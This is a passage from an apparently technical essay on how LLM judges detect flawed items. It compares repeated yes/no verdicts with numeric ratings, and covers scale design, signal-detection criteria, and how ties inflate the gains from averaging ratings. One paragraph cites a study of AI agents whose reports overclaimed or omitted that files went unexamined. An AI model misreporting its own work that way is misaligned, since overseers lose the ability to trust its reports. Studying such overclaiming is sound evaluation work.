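Curves of AUROC against the number of yes/no verdicts seem to be rare. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) plotted one for the ByteDance model of the same name, which they trained to check solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model reasons at length, then answers 1 if it judges the solution's final answer correct and 0 if not. They used the 30 problems from each of two years of the AIME, an American school contest, with 64 solutions per problem and 64 verdicts per solution, or about 123,000 verdicts per year. For each sample size, they randomly sampled that many verdicts for every solution, averaged them and computed the AUROC. They repeated this 2,048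 times to reduce random variation.

As Shi and Jin added verdicts, the AUROC improved and then levelled off. In the text, they give numbers only for the majority vote, whose accuracy rose from 94.5% to 97.5% on the 2024 problems and levelled off at about 96.0% on the 2025 ones. The gain on the 2024 problems removed more than half of the errors, but Shi and Jin had also used those problems to choose which version of the model to keep. They attribute the remaining errors to biases in the model that more sampling can't remove. Heimdall was already a very accurate judge, so a majority vote was unlikely to be wrong.

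Some hallucination research, such as *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), also plots AUROC against the number of samples. That paper varied the number from 3 to 20, and AUROC didn't rise consistently. But each sample was a fresh answer from the model under test, and the semantic scores depended on how far those answers agreed in meaning, so the result is weak evidence about asking a judge the same question again.

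The most useful numbers for low false positive rates come from Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They used LLM judges to discard as many invalid mathematical proofs as possible before human expert review, while losing very few valid ones. A positive is therefore an invalid proof, and the false positive rate is the share of valid proofs that the judge rejects. They compared a single verdict with the share of "reject" votes among sixteen, using two deliberately weak judges on two competition-level proof sets, Putnam100 and Hard2Verify, and one research-level set, FirstProof-Eval.

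| Judge and dataset | Invalid proofs caught, 5% limit: one verdict | 5% limit: 16 votes | 10% limit: one verdict | 10% limit: 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam100 | 0% | 38.4% | 0% | 45.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Hard2Verify | 54.4% | 69.2% | 54.4% | 75.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 35.9% | 43.3% | 48.8% |
| gpt-5-mini, Putnam100 | 0% | 58.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% |
| gpt-5-mini, Hard2Verify | 66.3% | 82.9% | 66.3% | 82.9% |
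| gpt-5-mini, FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 49.2% |

The zeros exaggerate the benefit of voting. Nie and colleagues count a single verdict as catching nothing if it rejects too many valid proofs to meet the limit, but a user could still meet the limit by following only some of the rejections, chosen at random. On Putnam100, gpt-5-mini's single verdict met the 10% limit but not the 5% limit, so its false positive rate must have been between 5% and 10%. Depending on the exact rate, a user could have met the 5% limit by following between half and all of its rejections, which would have caught between 32% and 63% of the invalid proofs. Sixteen votes caught 58.1%, so the real gain from voting could be anywhere from zero to 26 percentage points.

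Where the single verdict did meet the limit, sixteen votes caught between 5.5 and 21.2 percentage points more of the invalid proofs. Even this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because Nie and colleagues picked the best vote threshold using the same labelled proofs they then scored.

The clearest example is gpt-5-mini on Hard2Verify. Its single verdict caught 66.3% of the invalid proofs and rejected no valid ones, meeting even a false-alarm limit of zero. Since its only errors were missed invalid proofs, the right rule is to reject a proof if any vote rejects it. Sixteen votes under that rule caught 82.9%, still with no false alarms. The other 17% or so of invalid proofs were not rejected in any of the sixteen attempts. If every invalid proof had shared the average rejection rate of 66.3%, almost none would have been missed.

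Results at a limit of zero were otherwise very unstable. On Putnam100, gpt-5-mini caught an average of 28.5% of the invalid proofs with sixteen votes, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points across resamplings. At that limit, a single unlucky vote on one valid proof can move the threshold for the whole dataset.

Nie and colleagues detected invalid proofs better when the model voted on specific errors than when it voted on whole proofs. In their method, OSVerify, the model first proposes specific errors. It then votes sixteen times on whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof, and the highest vote share becomes the proof's score. With gpt-oss-120b on FirstProof-Eval, judging a specific proposed error gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for judging a whole proof. On Putnam100, at the 5% limit, OSVerify caught 70.4% of invalid proofs, while voting on whole proofs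 caught 38.4%.

More votes also helped with the narrower question when no false alarms were allowed. On FirstProof-Eval, going from 10 to 30 votes per proposed error raised the share of invalid proofs caught under that limit from 38.7% to 56.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 13.6% to 52.3% for gpt-5-mini. When a 10% false-alarm rate was allowed, a few votes were generally enough. A publisher who can tolerate hardly any false alarms may therefore benefit from many more votes than one who can tolerate some.

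### How much there is to recover

All of these gains depend on the judge giving different verdicts when asked about the same item repeatedly, at least for some items. A recent judge may seldom do so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 records in which an AI agent had left some of its files unexamined, and decided whether the agent's report admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. Over eight identical requests per record, the judge gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the records.

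That helps anyone who wants to rely on one verdict, but it leaves very little for averaging to improve. If split verdicts were equally common among positives and negatives, about 83% of the pairs that AUROC compares would contain no split, and eight votes would score those pairs exactly as one vote does.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a production system in which LLM judges check the output of educational software. Their verdicts were much less consistent. Raising a flag only if the same judge answered "fail" three times out of three cut the number of flags on a benchmark by about 40% on average for three of the checks: student safety, diversity and inclusion, and factual accuracy. So after one "fail", the next two verdicts were both "fail" only about 60% of the time.

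Reducing the number of flags improves detection only if sound items lose their flags at a higher rate than flawed ones. For the over-flagging judge in the earlier worked example, with yes-rates of 0.9 and 0.6, requiring three unanimous votes would remove 64% of the false alarms and 19% of the correct flags. The reported 40% doesn't separate false alarms from correct flags, so it can't be converted into a true or false positive rate. The developers called the result promising but not sufficient on its own.

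Some errors are also too consistent for a vote share to expose. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a test in which gpt-oss-120b checked AI agents' coding work against yes/no criteria, nine times per criterion. For 19.8% of the criteria, most of the nine verdicts were wrong. A single call on one of these criteria was right only 10.5% of the time, so the vote share would sit near the wrong end of the scale, and a moderate change of threshold wouldn't help much.

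Gulati and Wunder's results give an upper estimate of what averaging could recover. They had three open models judge their own answers on two sets of mathematics problems, without writing any reasoning first. Because no reasoning precedes the verdict, a judge's yes-rate at temperature 1 is the probability of "yes" at the verdict, so ranking answers by that probability gives the ceiling for the vote share. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, AUROC ranged from 0.522 to 0.703 for a bare verdict and from 0.696 to 0.873 for the probability. The improvement ranged from 0.145 to 0.291.

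A few votes would capture only part of that. Depending on the model and dataset, between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and a judge with a yes-rate of 0.98 gives five yeses in a row 90% of the time. In the 96% case, at least 87% of the answers would therefore have a vote share of exactly 0 or 1 after five votes. Most of their probabilities differed slightly, which helped to rank the answers, but a few votes are not enough to detect such small differences.

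## Why can one numeric rating beat several yes/no answers?

In Storf and colleagues' test, a single rating from 1 to 10 reached a partial AUROC of 0.905, while the average of five yes/no verdicts reached 0.495. At least three things could explain this gap, and each needs a different test.

One numeric rating may beat several yes/no answers because it has more levels. The average of five yes/no answers can take only six values, while a rating from 1 to 10 can take ten. To test this, the publisher could merge neighbouring ratings after collecting them, until only six values remain. If the extra levels matter, detection should get clearly worse.

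A rating may also beat yes/no answers because it lets the user choose the threshold. When the question is "Does this document contain a serious error?", the judge has to decide what counts as serious. To test this explanation, one can convert the ratings to yes/no verdicts at every possible cutoff and plot the ROC curve. If the true and false positive rates of the judge's own yes/no answers fall on that curve, those answers distinguish the documents as well as the ratings do, but at a poorly chosen threshold.

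Or a rating may reflect uncertainty that almost never changes the judge's yes/no verdict. The judge might rate one manual 6 and another 10, yet answer yes for both every time. The publisher could check this by testing whether, among documents that got five yeses out of five, the ratings still separate the flawed ones from the sound ones.

No published study appears to run all three tests on the same data, but there is some evidence on each.

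### How many levels a scale really has

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 values, but a judge that gives half of all documents an 80 and the other half a 90 is using only two of them. The effective number of levels corrects for this. If a share $q_i$ of the documents gets score $i$, then

$$\text{effective levels} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen documents get the same score. The judge that splits its scores evenly between 80 and 90 has a tie probability of 0.5, which gives two effective levels. If it gave 80 to nine documents in ten and 90 to the rest, the tie probability would be 0.82 and the scale would have only 1.2 effective levels.

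*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) compared five answer formats for using a judge to select training data. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-nano-30B) scored 15,406 chatbot responses to 4,000 prompts in every format. Three formats scored each response by itself: accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, and a rating from 0 to 100. The other two compared responses to the same prompt, either against one fixed response or in a tournament among all of them. The judges wrote no reasoning and always gave their most likely answer, so there was no repeated sampling.

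| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top choice also rated best by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Comparison with a fixed response | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

Each range covers the three judges. Choosing a response at random would match GPT-4's top rating 36% of the time. GPT-4's ratings served as the reference, so the last column shows agreement with another model rather than accuracy.

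The 0 to 100 scale offers twenty times as many values as the 1 to 5 scale, but it was worth only two to three times as many levels. The judges used between 33 and 37 of its 101 values, and most of their scores were multiples of five. These made up 75% of Nemotron's scores, 96% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's. Four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) accounted for 70% of DeepSeek's ratings. Gondara and colleagues also counted levels with a formula based on entropy, which gives rare scores more weight, and got 9.1 to 12.4, which is why they summarize a 0 to 100 scale as worth 7 to 12 levels.

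Storf and colleagues mention the same habit of defaulting to multiples of five as a reason for preferring the 1 to 10 scale. It would also explain why their 1 to 100 scale did no better, since a judge that rounds nearly everything to the nearest five or ten leaves most of the extra values unused.

A score from *K* votes can take *K* + 1 values, so it is worth at most *K* + 1 levels. Matching the 7.0 to 9.9 levels of the 0 to 100 scale therefore takes at least six to nine votes, depending on the judge. (This and the next two results are calculations, not measurements.) This minimum assumes that every possible number of yes votes is equally common, as happens when yes-rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trigger-happy judge in the worked example, with yes-rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and equal numbers of flawed and sound documents, gets only 3.9 levels from five votes and needs eleven to reach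 7.0. A judge that gives the same answer eight times out of eight on 91% of documents gets at most 2.4 levels from eight votes.

A rating usually has more levels than five votes, but extra levels only help if they put the documents in the right order. A judge could get a hundred levels by adding random digits to its score, without detecting any real differences. The tournament produced more levels than any other format, yet under all three judges its top choice matched GPT-4's less often than the 0 to 100 rating's did. Position bias was part of the problem. The tournament always showed the first-listed response in the first slot, and Nemotron favoured that slot so strongly that it chose the first-listed of four responses 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

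A single yes/no verdict has only two levels, but it could match the rating's score if it made few enough errors. The number of levels therefore can't explain the whole gap unless something also prevents the yes/no judge from setting its cutoff in a good place.

### What ties cost after training

Gondara and colleagues then tested whether the choice of format mattered in practice. They used DeepSeek's scores to pick the best response to each prompt, kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those, and fine-tuned a small model on each selection. Including baselines and repeats, they trained 66 models. For each of 300 new prompts, four other judges compared the models' answers with a strong reference answer.

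Selected data often beat random data, but no selection format beat another according to more than one of the four evaluation judges. Models trained on accept/reject selections did worse than those trained on 1 to 5 selections in all 12 comparisons, but the differences were smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, which was about 3 to 5 percentage points in win rate.

The formats had also picked very different data. At the strictest setting, the selections from two formats shared on average only 2% of their combined examples. Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections were good enough to beat random ones. That seems plausible, and it would mean that a scoring format can do well on a training test without finding any particular examples. A publisher looking for one flawed manual in a thousand, however, needs a format that finds that manual.

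A comparison of formats can also depend on how the chosen statistic treats ties. The accept/reject format ranked first for two of the three judges on Kendall's $\tau_b$, a common measure of rank agreement, because $\tau_b$ reduces the penalty for ties. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the judge accepts A and B and rejects C. Its $\tau_b$ is 0.82, although someone using these verdicts to pick the best item would choose A only half the time. AUROC avoids this problem because it gives a tie half a point, which is the expected score from breaking the tie at random.

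### Who sets the threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates how well a judge can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily it says yes. As in Cole's model, each verdict comes from comparing a hidden score, here called the evidence, with a cutoff. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the theory to language models and gives the standard formulas, where *H* is the true positive rate, *F* is the false positive rate and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve:

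$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence for positives and the average for negatives. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those two averages, and it is negative when the judge answers yes readily. The trigger-happy judge, with rates of 0.9 and 0.6, has a *d′* of 1.03 and a *c* of −0.77.

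Yes/no answers give only one point on the ROC curve, at whatever criterion the judge used. With a rating, each step on the scale acts as a separate criterion, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains for confidence ratings. A 1 to 10 scale gives the user up to nine thresholds to choose from.

These formulas can be used to estimate how much of the gap between one verdict and one rating a badly placed cutoff could explain. If the evidence for positives and for negatives follows two bell curves of equal width, a partial AUROC of 0.905 corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.9. A judge with that sensitivity would score 0.269 from a single verdict, Gemini's measured figure, if its cutoff were low enough to flag 37% of the negatives and 99% of the positives. With the best possible cutoff, the same judge would score about 0.79. On these assumptions, the badly placed cutoff accounts for about four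 fifths of the gap, and having only two levels accounts for the rest.

Gemini's cutoff may have been too high instead, or its sensitivity may have been lower when it answered yes or no. But there is good evidence that a model's cutoff moves easily. *Represented but misread* (2026) varied the wording of yes/no questions and measured the effect on the cutoff (the criterion) and on sensitivity (*d′*). Changing the order of the answer options shifted the criterion by 0.78 on average, but *d′* by only 0.16. Adding a sentence about how common yes cases were shifted the criterion by 0.42 and *d′* by 0.13. The cutoff therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and the person who writes the prompt can't easily tell where it will fall.

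Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found the same thing in recent models. They had ten models mark answers to 600 very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%, but the kind of mistake varied far more. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted, compared with 52.4% with a long, detailed prompt. On questions where the judges nearly all agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct ones. The researchers relied partly on the judges' consensus to decide which verdicts were right, which may have inflated the accuracy figures but probably did not create such opposite patterns of error.

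### Doubt that a verdict hides

The remaining explanation is that a rating can separate documents that get the same yes/no answer every time. Repeating the question doesn't move the cutoff between yes and no, so a slightly suspicious manual and a plainly wrong one may both get a yes each time. A judge that rates them can give the first a 6 and the second a 9. If Gemini had doubts that led to the same answer each time, that would help explain why its five votes gained less than independent answers should have.

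The token probabilities that Gulati and Wunder examined show that a model can have more information than a few verdicts would reveal, but not that its rating would reflect that information.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges that check how AI agents use software tools, let the judges answer 0, 0.5 or 1. It reports that removing the middle value reshuffled the ranking of the judges almost completely, and concludes that a 0.5 carries information about the judge's uncertainty. The reshuffling is weak evidence for this, because the conversion to two values counted every 0.5 as correct. Judges that often gave a 0.5 therefore gained the most, whether or not it was warranted. A fairer test would check whether items marked 0.5 were harder or more mixed than the rest.

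The test on unanimous documents would answer the question and cost less. The publisher would collect five yes/no answers and one rating for each of a few hundred labelled documents, then compute the AUROC of the ratings among the documents with five yeses. A value well above 0.5 would mean that the rating helps separate correct yeses from incorrect ones when the five votes can't, while a value near 0.5 would mean that it adds nothing for those documents.

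### Does the choice of scale matter?

Several recent studies compare rating scales, but most measure whether scores stay the same or match human scores, rather than whether they put items in the right order.

The best-known recommendation is a scale from 0 to 5. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

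That is weak evidence for a general rule. The results for the top two scales are very close, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. The 0 to 100 scale did best at rating how similar two sentences are, and 0 to 10 did best on open-ended chatbot answers. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the shorter scale didn't necessarily have fewer levels. Most importantly for detection, scoring every item one point too high lowers a judge's intraclass correlation but doesn't change its AUROC.

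Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested a wider set of designs in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*. Their 16 scales covered every combination of whole or decimal numbers, four lengths from 3 to 21 points, and versions with and without negative numbers. Five models used each scale to score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale moved a text's score by an average of about 0.10 on a range from 0 to 1, and moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high categories. Some of that movement is probably ordinary sampling noise, because at least three of the models ran at temperature 1.

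Toxicity scores changed most, much as they would if the cutoff had shifted. The models put 47% to 52% of comments in the high category on decimal scales centred on zero, but only 12% to 22% on decimal scales without negative numbers. They seem to have treated zero as "not toxic", even when it was the midpoint of the scale. Counting every score above the midpoint as toxic would therefore give very different results on the two kinds of scale. Setting the threshold from labelled examples could correct for most of the shift.

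Jo and colleagues also compared the scores with human labels. For sentiment, the rank correlation was between 0.87 and 0.95 on every scale. It was lowest on the three-point whole-number scales, at 0.87 to 0.90, so having very few levels slightly lowered agreement. For political leaning, agreement instead fell as whole-number scales got longer. However, the political labels describe the news outlet rather than the sentence being scored, so they are a poor guide to which scale is best.

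*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen scales, including deliberately awkward ones such as 0.3 to 0.7 and −3.7 to 8.9, and converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. Compared with a 0 to 5 scale, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points. A follow-up found that these shifts came mainly from where the range ended. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because 7 is a round number. That score converts to 80, although the same judge gave most answers full marks on the 0 to 5 scale. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer largely fixed this for mathematics problems, reducing the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%.

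Even so, when Kim and colleagues used six of the scales to score eight models on two benchmarks, the models' ranking never changed. They also measured how well seventeen judges separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and the AUROC ranged from 0.696 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.934 for GPT-5.4. They report one AUROC per judge rather than one per scale, so their results don't show which scale detects errors best, but they suggest that the choice of judge matters a great deal.

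In their data, GPT-5-mini gave the top score on the 0 to 5 scale in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. Two randomly chosen answers would therefore tie at least 62% of the time, which leaves no more than 1.6 effective levels, compared with two for a yes/no verdict that split the answers evenly. When nearly all the answers are good, a rating can be as coarse as a yes/no verdict, and the judge may need to be prompted to make finer distinctions near the top of the scale.

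Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for finer scales in their own rating tests. Judges using 0 to 1 with decimals or 0 to 100 differed from the average human score by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 for judges using 1 to 7 or −3 to 3. Judges using −3 to 3 had particular trouble rating toxicity, so fineness doesn't explain the whole difference.

### The case for yes/no questions

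Many people who build products with language models recommend yes/no questions instead of ratings. According to the AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), the difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective, and people often choose the middle of a scale to avoid a hard decision. A yes/no question forces whoever writes it to decide what counts as a failure. It also makes human labelling faster, because nobody has to debate between a 3 and a 4.

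Supporters of yes/no verdicts suggest two ways to keep the detail that a single verdict leaves out. One is a method from the consultant Hamel Husain, described by Willison (2024), in which an expert gives each result a pass or fail and writes a critique explaining why. The other is to ask several different yes/no questions. The AI Evals FAQ suggests counting how many of five expected facts an answer includes, instead of rating its accuracy from 1 to 5. BinEval, a framework described in NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, similarly splits each broad criterion into smaller questions so that a developer can see what to fix.

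A checklist adds up answers to different questions. If a manual passes four checks and fails the fifth because only its load table is wrong, the total reflects a real flaw in the manual. When a judge answers the same question five times, the answers differ only by chance. The success of checklists is therefore no evidence that averaging repeated verdicts works well.

The argument for yes/no verdicts most relevant to LLM judges is repeatability. Panaversity's *Building Graders with Binary Criteria* warns that the same response may get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. The grocery company Instacart chose yes/no verdicts over a 1 to 10 scale for evaluating its support chatbot, citing "greater consistency, simplicity, and alignment with human judgment" (quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Binary vs. graded LLM scoring*).

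Verdicts are probably more repeatable than ratings, but they would be even if the judge were no better at its task. Suppose a judge rates every sound manual 2, 3 or 4 at random and every flawed one 7, 8 or 9 at random. Two runs give the same rating only a third of the time, yet the AUROC is 1. If the publisher turns those ratings into verdicts with a cutoff of 5, every verdict becomes repeatable, but the judge is no better at telling sound manuals from flawed ones. The judge in the earlier example that never changed its answers had an AUROC of only 0.65.

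Measurements also suggest a weak link between repeatability and accuracy. Li and colleagues re-ran their 0 to 5 ratings at several temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 should make scores noticeably less repeatable, but agreement with the human panel fell only from 0.760 to 0.744 for a Llama model and from 0.810 to 0.782 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Instacart's claim of better alignment with human judgment is a stronger argument because it concerns accuracy. It could well be true when the judge's cutoff matches the one people use. A yes/no verdict then loses little information, and a rating with a badly chosen threshold could do worse. The publisher can find out whether the cutoffs match only by checking verdicts against human labels.

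Those labels can still be yes or no, as the AI Evals FAQ recommends. The judge doesn't have to use the same format as the editor. A clear definition of a serious error helps both, and the judge can apply it when rating from 1 to 10.

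## Does averaging help when the judge already gives ratings or preferences?

A publisher who switches from yes/no questions to ratings can still ask the judge more than once. At a temperature above 0, the judge might rate the same manual 7, then 8, then 7. The average, 7.33, falls between two possible ratings. Lail and Markham tested whether such averages make a judge more accurate, using one to eight ratings per item.

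### One rating against eight

Their items came from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that score chatbot responses. Each item has a prompt and four responses, only one of them right, so picking at random is right 25% of the time. In the precise-instructions category, for example, the prompt includes a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks which response obeys it. The factuality labels are less reliable because they come from two language models that had to agree on which responses were accurate.

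Lail and Markham used 1,753 items in five categories: factuality, focus (staying on topic), mathematics, precise instructions and safety. They gave the judge one response at a time, and it wrote a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10. They counted the response with the highest average over *K* ratings as the judge's pick. The models ran at temperature 1 with extended reasoning turned off.

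| Judge | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 8 | Cost at K = 8, relative to one GPT-5.4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight ratings cost only 5.0 times as much as one because Lail and Markham requested all eight in a single call and paid for the input once. Averaging three ratings gave about 70% of the total gain for all three models.

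The smaller models gained more, 14.4 points for mini and 19.1 for nano, compared with 9.8 for GPT-5.4. With eight ratings, nano nearly matched a single rating from GPT-5.4 at less than half the cost. It still trailed mini by 7.8 points, so averaging didn't make up for nano being the weaker model.

Claude models showed a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 72.3% with one rating to 82.7% with eight. The smaller Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% with eight, and adding a sentence to the prompt raised this to 85.8%, the best result in the study. Lail and Markham call this a 13.5-point gain over the baseline, but the baseline is a single rating from Sonnet, a more expensive model. They give no single-rating result for Haiku, so its improvement from averaging is unknown.

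### How much of the gain comes from ties

Lail and Markham counted a pick as correct only if the right response had the highest average, and they treated ties for first place as errors. Under this rule, a judge that gave all four responses an 8 would score 0%, well below random picking.

That matters because single ratings from 1 to 10 often tie. With one GPT-5.4 rating per response, 20.4% of items ended in a tie, compared with 4.5% with eight ratings. A user who needs a winner could pick one of the tied responses at random, at no extra cost, and would sometimes be right.

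How often they would be right depends on how many responses tied and whether the right one was among them. The following figures are calculations from the published accuracy and tie rates, and all but the first row assume that the right response was always among those tied:

| Treatment of ties | One rating | Eight ratings | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tie is an error (the published rule) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 9.8 |
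| Four-way ties, broken at random | 76.8% | 82.6% | 5.8 |
| Three-way ties, broken at random | 78.5% | 83.0% | 4.5 |
| Two-way ties, broken at random | 81.9% | 83.8% | 1.9 |

In the last row, the gain from averaging shrinks to about 2 points. The true gain is probably higher, since some ties must have involved three or four responses or didn't include the correct one. Lail and Markham don't break the ties down by size. At one point they describe a tie as all four averages being equal, but under their scoring rule, two responses sharing the highest average are enough.

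According to the published rates, GPT-5.4 with one rating was right on 71.7% of items, tied on 20.4% and picked a wrong response on 7.9%. With eight ratings, ties fell by 15.9 points, while right picks rose by 9.8 points and wrong picks rose by 6.1, to 14.0%. On net, then, 62% of the ties that were broken became right picks. If most ties were between two responses, that is only somewhat better than breaking them with a coin flip.

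Other researchers treat ties differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *Skill-RM* (2026) counts ties as non-wins, as Lail and Markham do, but notes that the released summaries for another system, OpenRS, left unresolved ties out of the calculation. If Lail and Markham had left ties out, GPT-5.4's accuracy would have fallen from 90.1% with one rating to 85.3% with eight, because averaging breaks ties and so adds items to the calculation that a single rating would have left out. AUROC gives half credit for a tie, so a publisher who measures detection that way should expect a gain closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

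The scoring rule may also explain a surprising result at temperature 0, where averaging eight ratings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. Lail and Markham attribute the variation among ratings to the hardware rounding described earlier, and conclude that averaging helps even at temperature 0. But when ties count as errors, even meaningless variation can raise accuracy by breaking them. If all the ties at temperature 1 were two-way and included the right response, adding a small random fraction to each single rating would raise accuracy from 71.7% to 81.9%, slightly higher than averaging eight real ratings did. The 4.6-point gain at temperature 0 may therefore have little to do with better judgment.

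A comparison between GPT-5.4 and mini also suggests that averaging mainly broke ties. As *K* rose from 1 to 8, the share of items on which the two models picked the same winner rose from 65.1% to 78.7%. The rank correlation between their scores for the four responses rose only from 0.761 to 0.785. Their rankings were about as similar as before, but the models more often gave a single response the top score.

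### Why a finer score is still worth having

Breaking ties is useful if the judge can detect a difference that its rating doesn't show. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an extreme example of a judge that used only about 20 distinct scores. When it rated four candidate responses, at least two tied for the highest score 99% of the time.

The researchers then asked the judge to compare the responses in each pair directly. On 3,662 pairs where the ratings had tied but the reference scores favoured one response, the judge stated a preference 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. It was right on 94.1% of the pairs with the largest differences in quality and 66.3% of those with the smallest. The judge could evidently tell many of these responses apart when it rated them. Because this experiment changed the question instead of repeating it,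 it doesn't show how much of the lost detail averaging would recover.

Even a small improvement over random tie-breaking matters when someone has to act on the scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 manuals all get an 8, 20 of them are flawed, and the editor has time to read only 50. Picking 50 at random finds 10 flawed manuals on average. If averaged ratings put 13 of the 20 in the top half, the editor can read that half and find 13 flawed manuals for the same amount of reading.

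DeepSeek-GRM, a 2025 family of models for scoring other models' responses, uses repeated sampling for the same purpose. Each model writes its own principles for judging a response, critiques the response against them and gives a score. The system runs this process several times in parallel and adds up the scores. A single score from 1 to 10 has 10 possible values, while the sum of eight scores has 73, from 8 to 80. Averaging the eight scores instead would rank the responses in the same order.

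The wider range is only an upper limit, because responses that get an 8 every time still tie at 64. Writing new principles for each sample may help separate them, because the judge might check a manual's arithmetic in one sample and its safety warnings in another. Samples vary in quality, though, and DeepSeek's researchers trained a second model, a "meta reward model", to guide the vote and get more improvement from additional samples than unguided voting gave.

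Training can also make a judge tie less often. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a judge that rates each response separately, and they reward it only if it scores the preferred response strictly higher than the rejected one. A tie therefore gets no reward, just as it got no credit in Lail and Markham's test.

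Averaging ratings can help much less when the measure doesn't depend on picking a single winner. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared a GPT-5 judge's ratings with those of 36 people. The judge agreed with the group's average about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants did. Averaging over more participants increased the agreement substantially, but averaging over more runs of the judge brought only modest gains. Runs of one judge tend to share the same biases, so averaging them cancels out less than averaging ratings from people, whose biases differ and partly cancel out.

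### A sentence in the prompt

Lail and Markham also tried adding one sentence to the prompt, different for each category. For mathematics, the judge was told to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. They fixed the sentences before collecting any data, so they couldn't choose wording that happened to produce good results.

With a single GPT-5.4 rating, adding the sentence raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% and cut ties from 20.4% to 17.4%. With eight ratings, it raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%. Averaging therefore helped far more than the sentence did under the published rule. But if ties are two-way and broken at random, a single rating with the sentence would reach 83.4% accuracy at 1.1 times the baseline cost, while eight ratings without it would reach 83.8% at 5.0 times the baseline cost.

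The sentence did not always help. In mathematics, GPT-5.4's single-rating accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2%, but Sonnet's fell from 75.3% to 68.1%. With eight ratings, Sonnet's accuracy fell further, from 89.0% to 75.3%. Even with only 183 mathematics items, a drop of nearly 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Instructions that help one judge can evidently harm another, so a publisher should test them on labelled documents, as it would any other change. The publisher also needs to know each document's category before choosing a sentence for it.

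Showing the judge a previously scored example helped less. It added 0.7 to 2.1 points with one GPT-5.4 rating, depending on the type of example, and made essentially no difference with eight.

### Why sending hard cases to a larger model failed

If the ratings for one response vary a lot, the judge is presumably uncertain about it. Lail and Markham therefore tried to save money by having mini rate every response and using GPT-5.4 only where mini's ratings varied widely. They tested three versions.

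- **Replacement.** If the standard deviation of mini's eight ratings exceeded a threshold, GPT-5.4's average replaced mini's for that response.
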